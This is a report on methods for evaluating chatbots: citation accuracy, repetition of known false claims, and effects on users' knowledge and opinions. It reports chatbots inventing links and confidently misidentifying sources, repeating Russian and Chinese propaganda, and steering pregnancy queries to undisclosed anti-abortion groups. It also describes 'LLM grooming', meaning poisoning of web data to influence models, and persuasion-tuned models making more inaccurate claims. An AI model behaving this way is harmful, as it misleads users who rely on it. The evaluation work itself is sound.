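Testers should publish both numbers, because a company can raise one without helping users much. If the chatbot dropped its three bad links, precision would rise to 1, but four of the ten statements would still have no support. Neither number measures whether the statements are true. The six supported statements could include a wrong pension age from the old newspaper article, and the other four could all be correct.

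The tester also needs a rule for citations that fully support a statement only in combination. For example, an answer might say that the pension age is rising to 67 and that the change will be complete in 2028. One cited page might confirm the new age and another the date. Together they fully support the statement, so it counts towards recall. But if precision requires each citation to support the whole statement by itself, both fail. It seems fairer to count a citation that supports a necessary part of the statement, as long as the tester applies that rule to every product.

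Some products list their links at the end or in a side panel, without connecting them to particular statements. The tester then has to search every listed page for support. This is slow, and it makes the test lenient, since an ordinary user is unlikely to do it.

### Opening and saving the pages

A link checker is a program that visits each address and records whether a page comes back. It can process thousands of links, but it misses some broken ones because some websites return a "page not found" message in a form that the software reads as a normal page. It also reports some working links as broken because some websites block automated visitors. A person should open every link that fails, and preferably a sample of those that pass.

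Testers who reach an error page can't tell from it whether the chatbot invented the address or the publisher moved the article. They can look for an older copy in a public web archive, which would show that the page once existed. Not finding a copy doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the address, because the archive may have missed the page.

Testers should save each cited page, and its final address after any redirects, within minutes of collecting the answer. If gov.uk updates its guidance before they check, a citation that was sound will look wrong.

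Paywalls cause a different difficulty, because the tester may see only the first paragraph of an article that the AI company can read in full under a licence. In the pension example, suppose two of the three pages that seemed irrelevant were behind a paywall and might support their statements. Precision is then between 9/12 (0.75) and 11/12 (0.92), and recall between 0.6 and 0.8. Leaving the two pages out would give a precision of 0.90, close to the top of the range, so testers who do that should say how many pages they left out. Buying a subscription is often easier.

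### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University's journalism school, tested whether AI search tools could find an article from an extract, and published the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* as "AI Search Has a Citation Problem". The researchers copied one extract from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers, using only extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. In February 2025 they gave the extracts to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

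Grading is unusually simple because each extract has one original and nobody needs to interpret an answer about politics or medicine. People checked by hand whether each reply gave the right article, publisher and address.

The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, which was then a trial version. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more extracts correctly than the free versions but also got more wrong, because they declined less often.

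The chatbots' links were often less accurate than their identification of articles. Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's replies contained a broken or invented address. Even when Grok correctly identified an article, it often made up the link. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page.

Other links led to copies of the article. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but for three of the ten Tribune extracts its paid version cited copies on other sites. This is a failure for the publisher, which loses the visit and the credit. A reader checking a fact may not mind, provided the copy is complete and the publisher hasn't since corrected the original. So whether to mark such a link as wrong depends on whether the test is meant for publishers or readers.

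The researchers also checked each publisher's robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a website doesn't want. Compliance is voluntary. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 extracts from publishers that had blocked it. It may have ignored the blocks or found the text elsewhere, such as in a copy on another site. Blocks can't explain all the failures, though. Copilot declined to answer most often, even though no publisher in the sample had blocked its crawler. ChatGPT found only one of ten articles from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI.

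The 60% figure is a poor guide to how often sources fail in ordinary answers. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. They also ran each query only once, and the products they tested are long out of date. The comparison with a search engine has probably aged best, because it shows that these tools failed at a task older software already did well.

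### Checking medical citations by machine

Checking that a cited article exists is easier than judging whether it supports a medical claim, which takes someone who can read the evidence. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) proposes automating that judgment because medical experts are expensive and the models change quickly. Its system, SourceCheckup, writes medical questions and scores how well the sources cited in a model's answers support those answers. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three American doctors 88% of the time.

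Agreement of 88% may be good enough for finding problems, but not for publishing an uncorrected error rate. If 10% of statements lack support, and the machine misjudges 12% of both supported and unsupported statements, it will flag about 20% of all statements as unsupported. Correcting for this requires separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, which a single agreement figure doesn't provide.

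The models that SourceCheckup tested in 2024 are also obsolete, so its method is now more useful than its results. A public body could apply the method to current products if it had doctors check a new sample each round.

### Which sources chatbots use about Hungary

A body that wants to know which sources chatbots rely on can start by counting those sources, as the Media and Journalism Research Center did for Hungary in its *AI Information Map*, published in August 2026. The center takes no government money and asks supporters for funds. It put 20 questions to the free versions of ten assistants in English and Hungarian, mainly between June 2025 and April 2026. It asked about subjects such as politics, public services and local life, and in some questions asked directly which news outlets to trust.

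The center rewrote each question in about 8,000 ways and archived some 320,000 answers, but its percentages come from only 400 answers that it coded, 40 of them from ChatGPT. That is equivalent to one answer from each assistant to each question in each language, so the thousands of wordings do little to reduce the effect of chance on the published figures.

The coded answers used or cited sources 4,435 times. EU institutions accounted for 4.7% of these, Reuters for 3.7% and Wikipedia for 2.7%. Telex, the leading Hungarian newsroom, came fourth with 2.4%. The ranking depends partly on the center's decision to combine all EU websites into one entry but count each news brand separately. A companion study, *AI Information Map Romania Released*, also found that no single outlet dominated.

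The differences between products and languages were much larger. EU institutions and Reuters supplied nearly a third of ChatGPT's citations, whereas the French assistant Mistral Vibe named 518 different outlets. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations for questions in Hungarian and 3.7% for questions in English. Someone who asks in English may get accurate information, but hardly any of it will come from journalists who cover the country in its own language.

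About 73% of the cited sources came with a usable web address. Mistral Vibe linked only 12% of the sources it named, so users would struggle to check most of its 518 outlets. ChatGPT linked all of its sources and Gemini 99%, so missing links now seem to be mainly a problem with a few products. The center didn't test whether the linked pages supported the answers, so these figures don't measure citation precision.

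The assistants also recommended Hungarian media outlets 779 times and warned against them 407 times. They gave a reference for 35% of the recommendations but only about 16% of the warnings. ChatGPT gave no references for either. Seven of the ten assistants warned users about Index.hu, a large news site, mostly because of its ownership, yet the site was the tenth most-cited source in the study.

### Advice on unwanted pregnancy

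A chatbot's list of sources can also direct users to organisations whose aims they don't know, which is a more immediate problem. AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates automated systems, reported in 2026 that this happens to people who ask about unwanted pregnancy. According to its main findings, quoted in *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister* (Moore, 2026), at least a quarter of queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website, and one such organisation, Profemina, appeared in around 17% of responses.

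Chernobylskaya, one of the journalists involved, explains the design. The team invented three women, aged 16, 28 and 36, and had each of them put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in German, English and Italian. The team collected the resulting 36 conversations between February and April 2026. *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* (Dotto, 2026) describes one in which ChatGPT gave an Italian 16-year-old a single answer that combined material from medical clinics, activist groups and an anti-abortion service as if all were equally reliable.

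Accounts of the study differ on the number of answers and on how the chatbots presented advocacy groups. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a blog post by the German IT company ctsd, puts the total at 270 answers, but 36 conversations of seven questions would give 252. The difference hardly matters for the 17%, which is about 43 answers out of 252 or 46 out of 270. The blog post also says that none of the answers disclosed Profemina's aim of dissuading women from abortion. Moore's account is milder, saying that the chatbots often presented health services and advocacy groups without clearly distinguishing them.

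The choice of questions matters more. The team based them on common Google searches, but three of the seven asked for other women's experiences of abortion, and AlgorithmWatch says such questions produced the most problematic responses. If real users ask these questions less often, they will also see Profemina less often. The seven questions in each conversation also built on one another, so a source that appeared early may have kept reappearing. The study is good evidence that the chatbots made referrals to Profemina across the three languages combined, but 17% is only a rough guide to how often users would see them.

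In Germany, a woman who wants an abortion normally needs a certificate from a counselling centre and then has to wait three days. The team also found that in 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed Caritas, the Catholic welfare organisation, alongside centres that issue these certificates, although Caritas stopped issuing them in 2002. This is a fault whatever one's view of abortion, because a woman who went to Caritas for a certificate would leave without one and lose time when she may have little left.

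### Who may judge a source

After the AlgorithmWatch report, 68 members of the European Parliament sent the European Commission written questions, including whether general-purpose chatbots could pose a "systemic risk" under EU law. *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026), an article on the Catholic news site InfoVaticana, reports the objections. ADF International, a legal group that opposes abortion, called the initiative censorship and argued that women should be able to find pregnancy centres and financial help. A representative of Heartbeat International said that the critics simply disliked seeing pregnancy centres in the answers. Heartbeat has an interest in the matter, since Moore reports that it has ties to Profemina.

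The Epoch Times ran its own test and found that four chatbots all offered continuing the pregnancy, adoption and abortion as options. AlgorithmWatch's complaint was about the sources, so this result doesn't contradict it.

American campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate have made the same kind of complaint. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, asked four chatbots what a crisis pregnancy center is and objected that three of them recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, or used it as a source. Campaign for Accountability (2025), a watchdog group, put two queries about "abortion pill reversal", an unproven treatment, to five AI tools. In half of the responses, the only phone number was for an anti-abortion helpline.

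The two groups would probably accept each other's record of which organisations the chatbots named, but they disagree about which of those organisations belong there. The best argument for publishing lists of sources without scoring them is that people with opposing views can apply their own standards to the same data. The Hungarian map takes this approach. It doesn't rate the outlets or grade the answers, and it attributes every warning to the assistant that gave it.

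Public bodies have another reason to be cautious about scoring news outlets, because a state-funded score can easily become an official list of approved media. Scores also go out of date. In Hungary, the assistants attached more warnings to the public broadcaster than to any other source, largely because of its political ties under the Orbán government. That government lost the April 2026 election and the broadcaster has since been restructured, but the warnings still described the old arrangement.

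An unscored list is of limited use when a frightened 16-year-old, or most readers of a report, would not recognise the name Profemina. A public body can add facts without ranking the sources: who owns or funds the organisation, its stated purpose, whether it provides the service the user needs, and whether the chatbot mentioned any of this. Two graders who disagree about abortion should still be able to agree on whether Caritas issues the certificate. Where an accepted outside standard exists, such as clinical guidance on an unproven treatment, the body can reasonably go further and mark a source as unsuitable. Some sources, including Russian propaganda sites, exist to spread falsehoods, and a false-claim test is a better way to study their effect.

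AlgorithmWatch didn't test chatbots in Ireland, so two Irish members of the European Parliament asked their government to do it. Moore reports that they want to know whether chatbots direct people to My Options, the Irish health system's service for unplanned pregnancies. A public body could check every answer for a referral to My Options without rating any other organisation.

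## Testing whether chatbots repeat known false claims

After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets falsely claimed that Ukraine had done it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a false-claim test that included this story. In this kind of test, testers ask a chatbot about statements they already know to be false. They can ask neutrally ("Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?") or in a leading way ("Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"). They can also use a hostile prompt, such as a request for a news report about Ukraine's attack, though NPR didn't. The testers then record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, corrects it or doesn't answer.

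Grading is fairly quick because testers have settled the right answer in advance. But they build every question around a falsehood, so the failure rate is a poor estimate of how often chatbots are wrong in general. If testers combine the results for all three wordings, the rate also mixes different harms. A wrong answer to the neutral question misleads the person who asked it. Someone who requests a fake news report probably knows it is fake, and the harm is to people who read it later.

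### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, runs the best-known test of this kind. It also sells AI companies data on false claims, including a product called FAILSafe that helps them block falsehoods, so it stands to gain financially if they take the problem seriously.

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), written by a NewsGuard editor, describes the company's method. Analysts take claims from NewsGuard's own database and ask chatbots about them while posing as, for example, a voter or a concerned parent. They use neutral, leading and hostile questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. In a typical round, each chatbot gets 30 questions covering ten claims.

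In June 2025, the false claim that chatbots repeated most was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the Israel-Iran war. NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers from the viral screenshots on the tracking site Flightradar24, found that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace, and confirmed this with the company (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025). Six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim. Two newspapers' websites had also repeated it, including Australia's News.com.au, which has a perfect reliability score from NewsGuard, so a chatbot could have failed this question by relying on a source that NewsGuard recommends.

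NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Figures for two months in between come from Talbot and Olson and from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The last column can be calculated from the others.

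| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Corrected the claim | Repeated, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rate of false answers nearly doubled, but the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share with false claims rose by about a third. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. For somebody following a war, it is probably a lot worse, since after a refusal they would at least look elsewhere.

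NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots had begun searching the web and stopped declining questions, so they found propaganda and treated it as credible. That is plausible for falsehoods too new to be in a model's training data. But search alone can't explain the results for Perplexity, which was built around web search from the start. The Decoder notes that it corrected every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

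NewsGuard also picks new claims for each round, so a difficult month for news can look like a decline in the chatbots' performance. By the definition used here, this is more a series of similar evaluations than monitoring. The scores for individual products depend on very few answers. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% over the year, or from two answers out of 30 to five.

The average weights every chatbot equally, however many people use it. Inflection's Pi, which repeated false claims 57% of the time in August 2025, counts as much as ChatGPT.

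The rate has since fallen from 35% to just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots and ten claims. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of even 0.05, the January figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the fall could be due to chance. NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but its public page for that round gives no overall rate, and readers must fill in a form to get the report.

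### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish enormous numbers of pro-Kremlin stories. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network. According to Sadeghi, the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. NewsGuard said Russian actors were flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models would absorb them, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

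A month later, the academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a very different result, with only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supporting a false claim. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four sessions of each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked.

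The choice of chatbots and questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, while the academics tested four of the most popular, and three of their 13 questions were relatively easy. The academics accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and of failing to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Sadeghi's account, in which the chatbots stated the claims as fact, contradicts the second accusation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full question set or grading rules, so outsiders can't check who is right.

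Some answers are hard to grade. In the academics' test, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites. Only four used the links to support a false claim, but about ten presented them as part of "conflicting reports", neither repeating the claim nor correcting it. Counting those ten as failures would raise the failure rate from 5% to between 7% and 8%, still far below a third.

The two organisations' tests also produced different results for individual products. In the academics' test, 21 answers supported a falsehood, and 14 of them came from Gemini. In NewsGuard's August round, only Claude did better than Gemini. Neither test used enough claims to rank the products reliably.

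The effect of wording is clearer in research that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published in October 2025. Odessa Journal reports that about 18% of the chatbots' answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The figure was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for hostile ones, so a tester could more than double the rate without changing the subject or the chatbot.

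Alyukov and colleagues reject the grooming explanation. All 34 Pravda links appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions rather than those about well-known falsehoods. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of question. They instead blame "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce and a chatbot uses whatever it can find.

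The argument is weakened by the fact that anyone trying to mislead chatbots has good reason to invent stories that nobody else covers. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Until somebody debunked the story, there was little else to find about him, and several chatbots repeated it. In this case propagandists created the data void and filled it themselves. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen, and Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the Alyukov study's findings are compatible with NewsGuard's.

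Neither test can show how far the Kremlin has succeeded in influencing the models. ISD says that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. The academics let each chatbot decide whether to search the web (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details*). This is realistic, but it makes it hard to separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieved from the web.

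NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) describes a second test of Pravda claims, run in May 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claim or gave no answer 24% of the time. Some no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. Testers should record whether a chatbot repeats a claim separately from which sites it cites, because a chatbot can still repeat a falsehood after its company blocks a list of websites.

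Data voids are a bigger problem in some languages than in others. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in seven languages, and in Russian and Chinese they repeated false claims or gave no answer more than half the time. Fact checks can help fill these voids, but not reliably. After Full Fact published its articles, some models corrected their answers, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

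### NPR's comparison with search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six widely used chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard supplied the narratives and fact checks, and entered a neutral and a leading question about each narrative. NPR graded the answers, so NewsGuard, which sells a remedy for such failures, did not decide how often the chatbots failed.

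NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled", which NPR also treated as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

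On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. This does not show an improvement on NewsGuard's 35%, because NPR left out hostile questions and less popular chatbots, which probably improved the results. NPR's treatment of muddled answers may have worsened them.

When comparing chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only the chatbots' complete failures, and counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the false claim. This standard is lenient on search engines, since one good link was enough even if a user would never have opened it. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the false claims and Bing's were much worse. Without this comparison, readers might take the chatbots' failure rate of about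 a quarter as a reason to go back to search engines, which did worse on these questions.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and said it had already updated some of them. The queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Evaluators can no longer use those questions to test whether the products have improved in general.

### How often users meet a known falsehood

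Google also told NPR that its questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. This is probably true, and it limits what a false-claim test can show about what the public sees. NewsGuard's 35% rate, for example, applies only when somebody asks about a falsehood of the kind in the test.

Suppose that 1 question in 200 touches on a known falsehood, and that chatbots repeat the falsehood in 35% of those cases. The share of all answers that repeat one is then

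1/200 × 0.35 = 0.00175, or less than 0.2%

The 1 in 200 is only an illustration. Calculating the real figure would require usage data, which Alyukov and colleagues suggest the companies publish in aggregated form. The true rate for ordinary users may be lower still, because few ask hostile questions. It must also vary a lot from week to week. If 1 question in 10 touched on a known falsehood in the first days of a war, the same calculation would give 3.5%.

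A small share of answers can still affect many people. At the lower rate of 0.175%, a chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would repeat a known falsehood 175,000 times a day. Public bodies should publish the conditional rate and make clear that they can't convert it into an everyday rate without usage data.

### When a government body decides what is false

In 2026, Reporters Without Borders, a non-profit that campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. The test measured whether the chatbots supplied this content, so it didn't require judging whether the content was true. According to The Insider, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and France's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*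 (2026) reports that some chatbots had opened pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

An RT article can be accurate, and the testers had asked for it, so these results don't measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. The attraction for a public body is that the EU's published list settles which outlets count. (Whether the chatbots broke the law is a separate question, which the organisation wants the European Commission to investigate.)

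In a false-claim test, the public body has to decide for itself what is false. It could rely on flight records to check the claim about the Chinese cargo plane. Political narratives are harder to check, and a state has its own interests in many of them.

The clearest example is the evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that the American institute, then called CAISI, published in September 2025. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

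*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers aligned with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's models on its own systems, so the results don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's app.

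There is a good case for testing whether chatbots repeat known false claims. Reuters' *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows* notes that Beijing openly polices Chinese models to keep them in line with "core socialist values". China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) explains that Chinese developers can check their models for political correctness with benchmarks that seem to come from university researchers. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that none of three leading Chinese chatbots would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017. A business that builds its own chatbot on a free Chinese model may not notice such gaps, and its customers are even less likely to. Some answers are also plainly false or evasive. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians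 in Bucha, DeepSeek repeated China's official position, while the other chatbots correctly identified the massacre as a Russian atrocity.

Most objections concern what CAISI left out. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complains that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias, and that nobody can reproduce results from its private benchmarks. Hartford makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, but the first complaint is hard to answer, because a model that repeats few Chinese narratives might repeat many American ones and this test wouldn't detect it. The 2–3% result therefore shows that the American models are less likely to repeat Chinese government narratives, not that they are more truthful about politics in general. Hartford also argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, which explains the result but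 doesn't make it less of a problem for users.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced this one with the words "American AI dominates". That kind of publicity gives readers outside the United States less reason to trust the evaluation, even if its measurements are accurate.

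A more basic difficulty is that a chatbot can agree with a government's talking point without saying anything false. Reuters describes a separate American exercise, run by the State and Commerce Departments, that scored models partly on how closely they followed Beijing's talking points, such as its claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. A grader can't look up who should own an island. CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, has a similar weakness, because its "CCP alignment score" doesn't separate false talking points from contestable ones. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with, and CAISI treats a higher score as more censorship. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

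Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its "strategic narratives". This test also covers only one rival state's narratives, and a model could score badly on it without saying anything false.

CAISI's scores don't yet form a series. It expanded the question set between the DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations and ran some of the older models on the new set. But its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 covers only capabilities and cost, so readers can't tell from these reports whether CAISI would have found more or less propaganda in V4 than in earlier models.

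A public body running a false-claim test could avoid many of these problems by testing only claims that documents or physical evidence can settle, and publishing that evidence with each verdict. It could report refusals and disputed political positions separately from false statements, and have fact-checkers outside government choose the claims. The claims would also need to include falsehoods that suit the body's own government. A British body, for example, would have to ask chatbots about false statements by British ministers as well as Russian ones.

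## Measuring what people learn and do when they use a chatbot

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot when they can claim their state pension, and 100 of them get the wrong age. The error rate is 10%, but fewer than 100 people may end up worse informed. Perhaps 40 check gov.uk and find the right age. Another 30 already believed the wrong age, so the answer leaves them no worse informed. The chatbot has misled the other 30. Some of the 900 who got correct answers would otherwise have relied on an old newspaper article, so the chatbot may have left people better informed overall.

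A chatbot can also give a poor answer because the question leaves something out. A tester always includes the date of birth, but the woman in Leeds may not think to mention it, and may then get a worse answer than any in the test. To measure harm, researchers have to find out what people ask, what they believe afterwards and what they do, and compare this with what would have happened without the chatbot.

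### Members of the public making medical decisions

A randomised trial makes that comparison by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what the researchers give them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial of this kind with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants read one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses.

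When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

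In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users' final lists were barely more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

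The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the loss. A list counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have had more chances to score. The gap is at least 12 points for the choice of response, where models and participants each gave a single answer. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups were people scored in the same way.

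Tests without human participants did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but across the scenarios their scores on that measure were unrelated to real people's scores. Evaluators who use simulated users to test long conversations should therefore check them against real users.

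The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are obsolete. Newer models would almost certainly do better on the scenarios alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The participants also weren't ill, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more fully or might panic.

Researchers can run trials in real care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomised 103 clusters of clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patient encounters from 2025. The users were clinicians, so the trial doesn't show how patients would manage by themselves.

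### Chatbots and web search for political knowledge

The UK's AI Security Institute used a similar design to study politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. Only 9% chose chatbots when asked, in the same survey, where they had found out about politics. The institute describes the 13% as people seeking information relevant to their vote, but the question behind that figure covered any UK political issue.

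In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. They were randomly assigned to use a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Changes in their ratings on the other two topics showed how much ratings would have changed without the research.

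Chatbot users and searchers both became slightly better informed. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among searchers, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for searchers. In further trials, instructing GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side had no detectable effect on what people believed.

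The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, describes the gains from chatbots and search as almost exactly equal, but the evidence for this is weaker than that wording suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05, on their statistical model's scale, as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show that the two were equivalent, the whole interval would need to fall within the negligible range, but it extends beyond both ends. Researching a topic had an effect of 0.26, so the true difference could be up to half that size in favour of chatbots, or about a third of it in favour of search.

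The trial is still good evidence that these chatbots don't leave people believing more falsehoods about the four topics. It can't detect errors about anything outside its 16 statements. The chatbots were also older models, mostly without web search, and many search engines now put AI summaries above their links, so both sides of the comparison are out of date. One author works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

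Other trials had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, at universities in Zürich and Bologna, compared a chatbot based on California's official voter guide with an ordinary digital guide around the November 2024 vote. The chatbot helped voters answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident. These conditions were more favourable than those for a general chatbot, because the chatbot used a source chosen in advance.

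### Persuasion and accuracy

A company or campaign can also instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute and several universities studied this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

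The researchers varied the models' instructions and training. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

They then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search did the marking, and on a subset its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims passed as accurate, but the most persuasive approaches did worse:

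| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o told to use facts and evidence, compared with other instructions | Higher | 62%, down from 78% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Open models that picked the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Open models trained on successful past conversations | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |

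The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. With that combination, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

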